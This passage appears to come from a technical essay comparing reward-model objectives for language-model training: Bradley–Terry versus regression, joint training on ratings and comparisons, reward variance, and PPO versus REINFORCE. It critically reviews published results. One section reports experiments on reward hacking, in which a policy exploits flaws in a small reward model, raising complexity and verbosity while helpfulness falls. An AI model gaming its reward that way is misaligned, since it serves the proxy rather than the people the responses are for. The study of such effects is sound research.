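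*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a version of the same proof, in which the ranking holds in the limit of infinite data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) adds that the reward model must also be flexible enough to represent any set of scores. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and generalise from one prompt to another, which obscures the voting rule but doesn't replace it with a better one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more broadly that Bradley–Terry training works like a hidden social welfare function, a rule for combining different people's interests into one ranking. It can violate standard requirements for such rules and give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, the 60% could get their way by claiming to prefer C to B, which would cut B's Borda count to 40%. Both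 objectives therefore combine people's opinions by a rule that developers rarely choose deliberately, and annotators can manipulate both.

### The matched comparison on HelpSteer2

Most comparisons of regression with Bradley–Terry use different prompts and responses for each, so they can't separate the effect of the objective from that of the data. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues avoided this by collecting preferences for the responses that HelpSteer2's annotators had already rated. They also wanted to train each model on labels collected for that type of model, because Bradley–Terry models trained on preferences derived from ratings had performed poorly in early experiments.

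They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in both ways and tested the results on RewardBench. The strongest Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch used scaled BT.

| Model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Regression, five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Scaled BT | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

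The result is a draw, since the lead of 0.3 points is well within the sampling error. RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs, so at about 93% accuracy, each average has a standard error of roughly half a point from the choice of pairs alone. Any variation between training runs would add to this.

The way the researchers chose the models adds to the uncertainty. For each run, they tested four checkpoints on RewardBench, the three with the lowest validation loss and the last one, and reported the best score. They tried three learning rates for each method. Choosing the best scores on the test itself inflates all three averages, probably by similar amounts. The five-attribute model came last despite a further advantage, since the researchers also chose its weights on RewardBench. The weightings they tried included putting all the weight on helpfulness, so these results are no evidence that the other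 four attributes help to rank responses.

The two methods also do not use exactly the same data. Bradley–Terry training used only the 6,766 pairs left after filtering, while regression can also learn from the ratings of both responses in the removed pairs. The regression models trained for two passes over the data, but the Bradley–Terry models trained for only one because they overfit on a second. The regression runs took three times as much computing time as the Bradley–Terry runs.

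Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in them. Plain BT scores 1.5 points below helpfulness-only regression, a gap that is harder to dismiss as noise. But regression on ratings also learns how far apart two responses are, which plain BT ignores, so the gap is better evidence against discarding preference strength than against comparing responses.

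Even when accuracy is equal, the two kinds of label may contain different information. The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated with the preference grade at 0.90, as expected when the same people rate and choose in one sitting. But among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. About 27% of all pairs had equal ratings, so roughly one pair in eight had a preference that the ratings didn't reflect. Rounding may create some of these ties. Ratings of 3, 3 and 4 average 3.33, which rounds to 3, the same as three ratings of 3. Squared error works just as well with unrounded averages, so developers could recover some of the lost information by not rounding. The preferences still missing are a reason to consider training on both kinds of label.

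### Forty smaller models

*A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* repeated the comparison in 2025 with 40 base models, from 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, and got a very different result. Regression beat plain BT on 37 of the 40. The RewardBench averages across all 40 models were 75.6 for regression and 62.6 for Bradley–Terry. A few examples show the spread:

| Base model | Regression | Plain BT |
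|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5 | 76.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Falcon3 10B | 85.9 | 57.7 |
| Phi-3 small | 72.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 59.0 | 61.6 |

The paper's own scores don't support its claim that the gap is much smaller for stronger models such as Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The gaps for those two models are 10.4 and 15.8 points, against an average of 13.1, and the smallest gaps are mostly among the weakest models. The scores also don't support the paper's suggestion that the gap might vanish at 70 billion parameters, though that would be in line with the tie on Llama.

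A more likely explanation is that the Bradley–Terry training went badly. The researchers report much more overfitting and instability with it. Their Bradley–Terry version of Falcon3 7B scored 50.6 on the Chat category, which is no better than guessing, while the regression version scored 96.6. By comparison, Afsharrad and colleagues trained scaled Bradley–Terry models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on similar data, and these averaged 76.8 on RewardBench.

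The amount of training may be part of the problem. One pass over 6,766 pairs in batches of 64 gives about 106 updates, while two passes over some 20,000 rated responses give about 600. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues' larger Bradley–Terry models did well after even fewer updates, but a small model may need more to learn a usable score from a new, randomly initialised layer. The regression models also benefited from some preference data, because the researchers chose the weights for the five attributes by testing them on a few hundred preference pairs.

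These results are still useful to developers with a small model and a small dataset, who may find regression easier to train. But they are poor evidence that squared error is the better objective, because we can learn little from a failed training run about how well the loss would work with better settings.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that ratings on a short scale are the wrong alternative to choices. A 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as a 1, so averages of such ratings have no clear meaning. They ask annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and fit the reward gap to the amount w:

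loss = (r_B − r_A − w)².

Money gives the scores a meaningful scale. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so it doesn't set a zero point. As a result, a rater's general leniency cancels out, but developers can't filter by a score threshold.

They argue against choices because choices don't show how to trade off one prompt against another. Two developers might be choosing between a language model that is better on a medical question and one that is better on a question of style. The developers might agree on which response is better for each prompt but disagree on which prompt matters more. Their labels would be identical, so no algorithm that uses only those labels can pick the right model for both developers. The level of agreement between annotators can't show how much each prompt matters either, because people would reject a spelling mistake almost as unanimously as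 dangerous medical advice.

Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 of these valuations from five annotators, who reported that each valuation took 6–10% longer than a simple choice. To make the annotators comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation. They justify this by noting that multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change which model is best. That is true for one person's reward, but using a different constant for each person changes how much each person counts in the average.

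They tested the idea by training policies directly, with DPO on the choices and with a squared-error version on the amounts. In one experiment, the two models being compared differed on only three prompts, so annotators could judge which model they preferred overall. The method that used amounts picked the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for DPO. This is direct evidence that people can usefully report the strength of their preferences, because the methods were tested against a separate judgement rather than the reported amounts.

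Full training on the human data gave weaker results. The policy trained on amounts favoured the preferred response in 51.6% of held-out pairs and the DPO policy in 51.1%, both barely better than chance. Weighting each pair by its stated value raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the policy trained on amounts had a win rate of 5.9% against GPT-4 and the DPO policy 3.8%, a difference of about ten prompts.

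All these experiments change both the labels and the loss. Training with squared error on choices alone, using the same fixed target for every pair as IPO does, would separate the two effects.

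## Training on ratings and comparisons together

In roughly one in eight HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators rated the two responses as equally helpful but still preferred one. But ratings fix the zero point of the reward scale, which comparisons leave undetermined. A developer with both kinds of label can train a reward model on one and then the other, or on both at once.

### Ratings first, then comparisons

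Wang, Bukharin and colleagues continued training their helpfulness regression model on the preference pairs with a BT loss. This second stage lasted only about 53 updates, but the model already produced usable scores beforehand. The table gives RewardBench averages.

| Loss on the preference pairs | Starting from Llama | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.0 |
| Plain BT | 91.5 | 92.7 |
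| Margin BT | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled BT | 92.7 | 93.7 |
| Scaled BT, extrapolated | – | 94.1 |

Starting from the regression model raised all three BT scores by 1.0 to 1.5 points. But only scaled BT, which weights each pair by the strength of the preference, scored higher than the regression model.

Extrapolation multiplies the change that BT training made to the weights by 1.52. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues chose this factor from 28 candidates, so part of the extra 0.4 points may be luck.

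The 0.7-point gain from scaled BT is also fragile, since it amounts to about 20 of RewardBench's 2,985 test pairs. After the paper was submitted, RewardBench's maintainer pointed out that 42 of the roughly 10,000 training prompts shared a seven-word sequence with a test prompt, often just a template such as "I want you to act as a novelist". Retraining without those prompts gave a score of 93.3, which cuts the lead over regression to 0.3 points. The drop could have come from leaked test material or from training noise, but either explanation makes the original gain less convincing.

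The second stage also depends on clean labels. The model scored 92.7 when the researchers put back the 10% of tasks on which annotators disagreed most, and 92.3 when they also averaged all the annotations instead of the three most similar. Both scores are below the 93.0 it had before training on comparisons.

The BT loss used in the second stage doesn't keep scores on the 0–4 rating scale, and RewardBench doesn't test for this. A developer who wants to filter responses by a fixed threshold should therefore keep a copy of the regression model.

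### Turning old ratings into new pairs

The second stage adds more training, a different loss and new labels. To isolate the effect of the new labels, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues repeated the stage with pairs derived from the original helpfulness ratings. They again started from the regression model, used scaled BT and ran the same search over settings. This model scored 92.9, compared with 93.7 for the one trained on the collected preferences and 93.0 for regression alone.

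So more training with a BT loss did not help by itself. The number of pairs can't explain the difference either. Ratings differ in about 73% of HelpSteer2's pairs, so there are roughly 7,300 converted pairs, slightly more than the number of collected preferences. Most likely, the converted labels contain nothing that wasn't already in the regression model's training data.

But the preferences are also a second measurement of the same responses, and a second round of ratings might have helped just as much by averaging out errors. The filtered preferences were more consistent than the helpfulness ratings, with an agreement of 0.878 against 0.791, so they may have helped because they were less noisy. A run with new ratings would separate these explanations, but the published ablations don't include one.

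The choice of loss may also matter. With the collected preferences, switching from plain to scaled BT raised the score by 1.0 point, slightly more than the 0.8 points gained by switching labels. Each figure comes from a single selected run on a benchmark with a sampling error of about half a point, so repeated runs are needed to confirm either effect.

An experiment with DPO gives firmer evidence that the collected preferences are better labels than the converted ones. The researchers trained policies on each set of pairs and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to judge answers to 805 instructions and corrects the scores for length. Training on the collected preferences gave a score of 40.4 (standard error 1.7), and training on the converted ones gave 32.6 (standard error 1.4). The starting policy scored 38.1, so training on converted ratings made it worse. None of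 these policies trained on the ratings directly, so the test doesn't show how much preferences add to a model trained on ratings.

### Comparisons first, then ratings

Reversing the order gave 92.2, lower than either regression or scaled BT alone. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues attribute this to mismatched scales. BT scores can run from about −35 to 5, while helpfulness ratings run from 0 to 4. If a response rated 3 starts with a score of −15, its squared error is 324 and the slope has a magnitude of 36. A new output layer that predicts 0 would start with an error of 9 and a slope of magnitude 6. Very large early updates could destroy much of what the network had learned from comparisons.

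The range they cite comes from a different model, though. They had trained that model, their best one, on ratings first and had extrapolated its weights. A simple test would be to rescale the scores s to a·s + b, choosing a and b to match the ratings as closely as possible, and to start the regression stage from the rescaled scores. If a is positive, this keeps the order of the responses and removes the mismatch. If the benchmark score stayed at 92.2, the mismatch would not be the cause.

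Another possible cause is that training on ratings can undo what the model learned from comparisons. Suppose responses A and B are both rated 3, but annotators prefer A. BT training moves their scores apart, and squared error then pulls both back to 3. In the original order, BT training comes second and can erase the zero point of the ratings instead, but that doesn't lower RewardBench scores. The benchmark therefore favours training on comparisons last.

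### Two outputs from one network

ArmoRM is trained on both ratings and comparisons. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), developers first train a regression model on several attributes, then use the BT loss to train only a gating layer that combines the attributes into one reward. The comparisons supply the attribute weights, which the ratings can't provide. So although ArmoRM is usually classed as a regression model, its final score relies on BT training.

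Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train on both kinds of label at once. The language model turns a prompt and a response into a hidden state f. One linear layer, w, turns f into a preference score, and another, W, predicts a rating for each attribute. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(w·(f_c − f_r)) + ‖Wf − y‖²,

where c is the chosen response, r the rejected one and y the list of ratings. The first term is an average over preference pairs and the second an average over rated responses, which can come from a different dataset. Both terms change the shared network.

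After training, developers can use the preference score, the mean of the predicted ratings, or the average of the two. For HelpSteer2, the mean rating counts verbosity as much as correctness, so it favours long answers.

### What the theorems establish

Zhang and colleagues connect the two objectives through the sigmoid, which converts a reward gap into a preference probability. Its slope never exceeds ¼, so if a predicted reward gap is off by 0.4, the predicted probability is off by at most 0.1. Accurate scores therefore give accurate preference probabilities. The reverse doesn't hold, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

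Their first theorem states that

mean predicted rating ≥ c × preference score − ε.

It assumes that the hidden states are bounded and that, in both datasets, the features vary in every direction. It also assumes that the rating outputs are, on average, at least as high for chosen responses as for rejected ones. The constant c is the average gap in mean predicted rating between chosen and rejected responses, divided by their average gap in preference score. If chosen responses lead by 0.5 in rating and 2 in preference score, c is 0.25.

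Zhang and colleagues conclude that a high preference score ensures a respectable rating, which would explain why the preference score works well alone. But the guarantee is useful only if ε is small, and the proof's formula for ε divides by the square root of the features' smallest variance in any direction. If that variance is 0.0001, ε is a hundred times larger than if it were 1. Hidden states have thousands of entries and probably vary very little in some directions. With c = 0.25 and ε = 5, a preference score of 8 would guarantee only a rating above 0.25 × 8 − 5 = −3, on a scale that starts at 0.

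The proof also replaces the BT loss with (d − 1)², on the grounds that both losses lead to weights that point in the same direction, but this isn't true in general. In the earlier example, the responses have true rewards S = 3, A = 2, B = 1 and W = −1, and annotators compare only S with A, B with W, and S with W. BT training recovers the true order. The squared loss, with W's score set to 0, gives S 0.96, B 0.76 and A 0.50, so it ranks B above A. The theorem therefore describes a model trained on comparisons with the squared loss instead of the Bradley–Terry objective.

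A second theorem states that joint training lowers the expected squared error of both outputs. The proof uses Fisher information, which measures how precisely data determine a model's weights. Adding a dataset can't reduce this information, so the estimates should vary less. The proof assumes that one set of weights is right for both kinds of label, and it would apply equally well if the added data were more comparisons instead of ratings. It guarantees a strict improvement in every case only if the ratings add information about every direction in which the weights can change. But 20,000 responses with five ratings each cover at most 100,000 directions, and the smallest model in the main experiments has about 2 billion weights.

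### Ranking accuracy and the 7B model

The experiments are better evidence than the theorems. Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B on two mixes of data. The larger had 400,000 preference pairs from Unified-Feedback and GPT-written ratings of 240,000 responses from UltraFeedback. The smaller had 40,000 of those pairs and HelpSteer2's 20,000 human-rated responses. The table gives RewardBench averages.

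| Base model and data | BT alone | Joint, preference score | Regression alone | Joint, mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, larger | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, smaller | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, larger | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, smaller | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

The jointly trained models scored 3.5 to 13.9 points higher than the baselines in every comparison. But they were trained on both datasets and each baseline on only one, so the extra data could explain the gains. Zhang and colleagues also took the Bradley–Terry-only scores from an earlier paper instead of training those models themselves.

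A smaller experiment controlled for the data by deriving the preference pairs from the ratings, as Wang, Bukharin and colleagues did. With Llama 3.2 3B, joint training beat regression alone by 5.5 points on HelpSteer2 and 6.3 on UltraFeedback. Adding the BT loss helped here without new labels, unlike with the 70B model.

The models' different starting points probably explain the conflict. The 3B regression models scored 51.3 and 50.0, about what guessing would give, while the 70B model scored 93.0. A pairwise loss may help a small model that has failed to learn from ratings, but make no difference once regression works. The improvement on HelpSteer2 was also uneven, with accuracy rising from 54.2 to 73.3 on Reasoning but falling from 55.8 to 50.7 on Chat. For comparison, a public reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B scores 90.9 on RewardBench, although its training data and method differ.

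An analysis of RM-Bench suggests that adding comparisons to the training makes style much less influential on the mean rating. On pairs of responses that have the same style but differ in a key piece of information, a regression model trained on HelpSteer2 rated the better response only 0.08 higher in helpfulness on average, in normalised units, and the variance of the gap in complexity ratings was 1.29. After joint training with 40,000 pairs, the average helpfulness gap was 0.43 and the variance of the complexity gap was 0.11.

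The paper's best-known claim is that a 7B joint model beats a 70B baseline trained on the same ratings. Zhang and colleagues repeat it in the abstract of the version published at ICLR in 2026. The 7B model scored 89.0 and the 70B model 88.8, a difference too small to distinguish from noise. The 7B model was also trained on 40,000 preference pairs that were not used for the 70B model, both through the joint loss and through an added gating network like ArmoRM's. Without the gating network, the same setup scored 79.9, so the network adds about nine points.

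The comparison also depends on the baseline. The 70B model was built on Llama 3. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained regression models on the same ratings but built them on the newer Llama 3.1, and these scored at least 92.4. The 7B result shows that extra comparisons can make up for a smaller model, but not that the joint loss makes up for a difference of 63 billion parameters.

### Reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts

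Zhang and colleagues also tested whether joint training prevents reward hacking (over-optimising a policy against a reward model). They took the policy's prompts from a different source than the reward model's training data.

They trained Gemma 2B reward models on Skywork AI's 80,000 preference pairs. For the joint model, they added HelpSteer2 ratings only for samples already in those pairs, so it received more labels but no new text. The policy, also Gemma 2B, answered prompts from Unified-Feedback. A 7B "gold" reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback scored the answers. They optimised the policy by best-of-n sampling, with n up to 405, and by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, with no KL penalty.

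The joint model's gold score rose steadily under both PPO and best-of-n. Averaging the scores of separately trained BT and regression models worked under PPO but did worse than BT alone under best-of-n, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the weak regression model. Using only the joint model's preference score worked about as well as averaging it with the ratings, so the ratings seem to help mainly by changing the shared network during training.

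To see what went wrong with plain BT, the researchers tracked five attributes of the policy's answers. Complexity and verbosity rose, while helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With the joint model's preference score as the reward, all five rose. But the researchers measured the attributes with the joint model's rating outputs, which share a network with that reward. A policy that exploited a flaw in this network could raise both its reward and its apparent quality.

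With Mistral 7B as the reward model, plain BT led to no clear reward hacking on the unfamiliar prompts, although the joint model still did better. Reward hacking may therefore be partly specific to small reward models, which the policy was free to exploit because there was no KL penalty.

In a separate test on 500 prompts, GPT-4o as judge preferred the policy trained with the joint model to the one trained with plain BT in 75.7% of cases with the smaller datasets and 71.3% with the larger ones. These margins are far too large to be explained by the choice of prompts. However, the prompts came from Unified-Feedback, which the reward models had trained on, so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar prompts. The judging instructions also included level of detail as a consideration, which could favour longer answers.

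The benefit of combining them depends on balancing the two terms of the loss. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on the ratings term from 0.01 to 10. At 0.01, the rating outputs did slightly worse than regression alone, and at 10, the preference score did slightly worse than BT alone. At weights in between, both beat their baselines.

### Whether the comparisons need Bradley–Terry

The sequential experiments are evidence that collected preferences contain useful information that the original ratings lack. The joint experiments are evidence that training on ratings and comparisons together can make small reward models more accurate and harder to exploit. Neither design shows that the Bradley–Terry (BT) objective is necessary, because every hybrid tested here learned from its comparisons with some form of BT loss, and another pairwise loss might have done as well.

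Squared error, for example, can combine the two kinds of label in a single score. Suppose responses A and B both have a rating of 3, and annotators slightly prefer A, a grade of 1. Minimise

(s_A − 3)² + (s_B − 3)² + (s_A − s_B − 1)².

The solution is s_A = 3.33 and s_B = 2.67. Replacing the last term with the BT loss, −log σ(s_A − s_B), gives 3.20 and 2.80. Both losses break the tie in A's favour and keep the average score at 3, so the reward model learns from the comparison without losing the rating scale.

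A direct test would start from the same regression model and collected preferences and compare three losses: scaled BT, this squared error, and the classification loss that Sun and colleagues propose. Each loss would need its own tuning and several random seeds. Adding a second round of ratings as another condition would show whether the benefit comes from comparing responses or just from having more labels.

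## Whether a better ranking gives a better policy

Most comparisons of objectives so far measure only accuracy on held-out pairs, usually those in RewardBench. But developers want better responses, either from best-of-n sampling or from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A reward model can do well on one of these three measures and badly on another, so an objective that raises RewardBench accuracy by a point won't necessarily improve the responses users get.

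### Three measures that can disagree

Suppose a policy gives four responses to a prompt equally often, and their true rewards are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The table compares three reward models. The best-of-n column assumes that all four responses are among the samples. The last column gives the average true reward of the best policy under a KL penalty with β = 1.

| Reward model | Scores | Pairs in the right order | True reward of the best-of-n pick | Average true reward after reinforcement learning |
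|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gaps | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 100% | 3 | 1.62 |
| Two worst swapped | 1, 0, 2, 3 | 83% | 3 | 2.44 |
| Two best swapped | 0, 1, 3, 2 | 83% | 2 | 2.09 |

The reward model with small gaps orders every pair correctly, but its policy barely improves on the starting average of 1.5. Each of the other reward models misorders one pair in six. Swapping the two worst responses does little harm, but swapping the two best makes best-of-n sampling pick the wrong response and gives a worse policy.

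Cutting β to 0.1 for the small-gap model would raise its policy's average to 2.49, the highest of the three. So testing every reward model at a single value of β partly measures the scale of the scores. To compare objectives fairly, a developer would tune β for each one, or compare policies that have moved equally far from their starting point.

### Reward variance and the speed of training

The choice of β determines which policy is best, but training also has to reach that policy in a limited number of steps. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the speed of training depends on reward variance, the variance of the scores across a policy's responses to one prompt. This variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn at random.

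To see why this matters, take a policy that gives response A with probability p and response B otherwise, and let d be the reward gap between them. A language model computes its probabilities from internal scores called logits. Raising A's logit increases the average reward at a rate of

p(1 − p)d = √(p(1 − p)) × √(reward variance),

because the reward variance is p(1 − p)d². At p = ½, a gap of 1 gives a slope of 0.25 and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.025. With the same learning rate and no KL penalty, the smaller gap makes training take ten times as long. Best-of-n sampling would pick A in both cases.

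Razin and colleagues prove that, for language models in general, raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3). Cutting the reward gap to a tenth cuts the variance to a hundredth, which multiplies this lower bound by about 4.6.

Putting all reward models on a common scale doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose a reward model scores gibberish at −10 and every fluent answer between 0 and 0.1. A policy that often writes gibberish gets a strong training signal, but one that writes only fluent answers gets almost none. The best reward model for one policy can therefore be a poor choice for another, as Razin and colleagues also prove.

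In the most extreme construction, a reward model that misorders almost every pair raises the true reward faster than one with a perfect ranking, because it scores one good response far above all others. For best-of-n sampling, however, a perfect ranking is always optimal.

### Testing variance against accuracy

Razin and colleagues tested the theory with ArmoRM as the simulated annotator and Pythia-2.8B as the policy. They trained five reward models with the BT loss, using pairs of the policy's own responses for some prompts and pairs from UltraFeedback for the rest. A sixth reward model ranked responses exactly as ArmoRM did, but with much smaller gaps between rewards.

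| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

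After one pass over the prompts, the increase in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83. It correlated with accuracy on the policy's own responses at −0.28 and with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses at −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

These figures make accuracy look less useful than it is. They cover only six reward models. Among the five ordinary ones, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses have a correlation of 0.999, so we can't tell from those five which of the two matters. The negative correlation for accuracy on the policy's responses probably comes from the sixth model, which the researchers built to combine a perfect ranking with low variance.

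A more natural test is to train directly on ArmoRM's scores, which were the true reward in this experiment. A learned reward model still raised the true reward faster than this during the first couple of passes. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward models and sometimes fell. Accurate reward models also typically needed less KL divergence to reach a given true reward. High variance therefore helps most when training is short, and accuracy matters more as training continues.

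A second experiment used four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9. The least accurate model had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most, but the true reward did not rise with it. The reward model that produced the highest true reward depended on the starting policy and wasn't always the most accurate one.

The five trained reward models used the same objective but different data, so the main experiment doesn't compare losses. But the choice of loss affects the gaps between scores even when it doesn't change their order. For example, squared error trains a reward model to give the same score to any two responses with the maximum rating, so a policy that mostly writes such responses gets little signal from the scores.

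Afsharrad and colleagues claim that small errors are critical for reinforcement learning because confident mistakes can misguide the policy, but the variance of the scores also complicates this claim. If their ordinal model makes smaller errors only because all its scores are closer together, it also gives a weaker training signal, and rescaling the scores to restore that signal would make the errors larger again. Comparing policies trained with each reward model would settle whether the ordinal model has a real advantage, but they evaluated their losses on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which are benchmarks for reward models.

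### Seventeen reward models under PPO

In the RewardBench 2 study, benchmark scores correlated with best-of-16 results at 0.87. The correlation mostly disappeared in reinforcement learning, where Malik and colleagues used PPO and 17 of their own BT reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on demonstrations. That model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before PPO, and a version trained by DPO on the same preference data as many of the reward models averaged 60.3.

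The table shows seven of the 17. The last two columns average different sets of tests, so their levels aren't comparable with each other.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, both datasets, two passes | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu base, high learning rate, one pass | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu base, high learning rate, three passes | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
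| Tulu base, flipped labels, least bad | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu base, flipped labels, worst | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama base, both datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

Nine reward models had a Tulu base, normal labels and training prompts that matched the policy's. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. In this group, the reward model with the worst best-of-16 result produced a better policy than the one with the highest benchmark score. Accuracy still mattered when it was very low, as the worst reward model with flipped labels made the policy much worse than it was at the start.

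Malik and colleagues tried several settings for each reward model and reported the best intermediate checkpoint, which may hide some differences between the reward models. That checkpoint can come from before the policy over-optimises, so a reward model that is easy to exploit may look as good as a robust one.

The Llama-based reward model gave the highest best-of-16 result of all 17, yet PPO with it barely improved the policy. Rerunning PPO with a weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap. The researchers conclude that the reward model and the policy should descend from the same model, and that developers should copy a good reward model's training recipe instead of using its weights. Reward variance could explain part of the problem, since it depends on the policy, but confirming this would require measuring the variance for these pairs of models.

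A reward model can improve a policy from a different lineage. Wang, Lee and colleagues did this in *Nemotron-Cascade*, where they used their 72-billion-parameter reward model, built on Qwen2.5, to train much smaller policies built on Qwen3, a later generation. The policies improved considerably. They took the policy's prompts from the reward model's training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. That problem with unfamiliar prompts is consistent with the lower PPO results for the reward models trained only on Skywork data.

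In the PPO experiments, the nine matched reward models differed by up to 19 points on RewardBench 2, but the policies trained with them scored within 1.2 points of one another. A one- or two-point advantage for one loss over another on the original RewardBench is therefore a poor reason to expect a better policy.

### Policies trained on HelpSteer2-Preference

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then trained policies from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They adapted plain, margin and scaled BT to DPO. For reinforcement learning, they used their best reward model, which was trained with regression and then scaled BT and scored 94.1 on RewardBench.

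All three tests in the table use a GPT-4 model as the judge. MT-Bench scores range from 1 to 10. The length column gives the average number of characters in each policy's MT-Bench responses.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 | 1,502 |
| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 1,497 |
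| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| PPO, older regression reward | 8.71 | 38.2 | 49.3 | 1,506 |
| PPO, scaled BT reward | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| REINFORCE, scaled BT reward | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |

The differences between the three DPO losses are within the tests' margin of error. Their Arena-Hard scores differ by at most 0.3 points, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±2.7 points. Their AlpacaEval scores differ by at most 0.7 points, with standard errors of about 1.7. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues call scaled DPO the best and credit its use of preference strength. But its clearest lead is on MT-Bench, which has only 80 two-part questions and which they also used to choose checkpoints.

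Scaled BT's 1.2-point advantage over plain BT in reward models trained from scratch did not carry over to DPO. This is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning, because DPO trains the policy without a separate reward model. The researchers searched over learning rates and KL penalties, and plain DPO ended up with a KL penalty ten times as large as the other two. The search gave each loss a chance to perform well, but the final runs differ in more than the loss.

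PPO with the scaled BT reward model raised the policy's Arena-Hard score from 55.7 to 58.6, while PPO with the older regression model lowered it to 49.3. The gap can't be attributed to the Bradley–Terry objective alone, because the two reward models differ in almost every other way. The older one used Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1, wasn't trained on the collected preferences, and scored 88.8 on RewardBench. The newer one was first trained with regression. Its policy also went through two rounds of PPO, while a second round didn't improve the policy trained with the older reward model.

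Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained a helpfulness regression model on Llama 3.1 that scored 93.0 on RewardBench, slightly above the best BT model trained from scratch. Running PPO with each of these two models would have come much closer to isolating the effect of the objective, but the published policy results don't include this comparison.

Their largest difference comes from the optimiser. Replacing PPO with REINFORCE, an older, simpler algorithm, raised the Arena-Hard score from 58.6 to 85.0 with the same reward model. Both algorithms subtract a baseline from each response's reward, so that better-than-expected responses become more probable. PPO estimates the baseline with a second neural network, called a critic. This version of REINFORCE samples four responses to each prompt, and each response's baseline is the average reward of the other three. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 6,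 the best response has a baseline of 2 and gets 6 − 2 = 4.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the critic introduces bias and instability. The Bradley–Terry objective may add to this because it doesn't fix a zero point for each prompt's rewards. Subtracting the average reward of the other three responses cancels any constant added to all of a prompt's rewards, whereas a critic has to predict that constant. The critic started as a copy of the reward model, which should make the constant easier to predict.

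The 26-point gain may not come from the algorithm alone either. REINFORCE sampled four times as many responses per training step as PPO and used 64 node-hours of computing to PPO's 50. Its responses were also 27% longer than the starting model's. In the table, both policies with longer responses than the starting model score above it on Arena-Hard, and every policy with shorter responses scores below it, so the judge may be rewarding length. But length can't easily explain the whole gain, since REINFORCE also leads PPO by 13.8 points on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length. The REINFORCE policy stayed within a point of the starting model on tests of knowledge and mathematics.

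### The missing comparison

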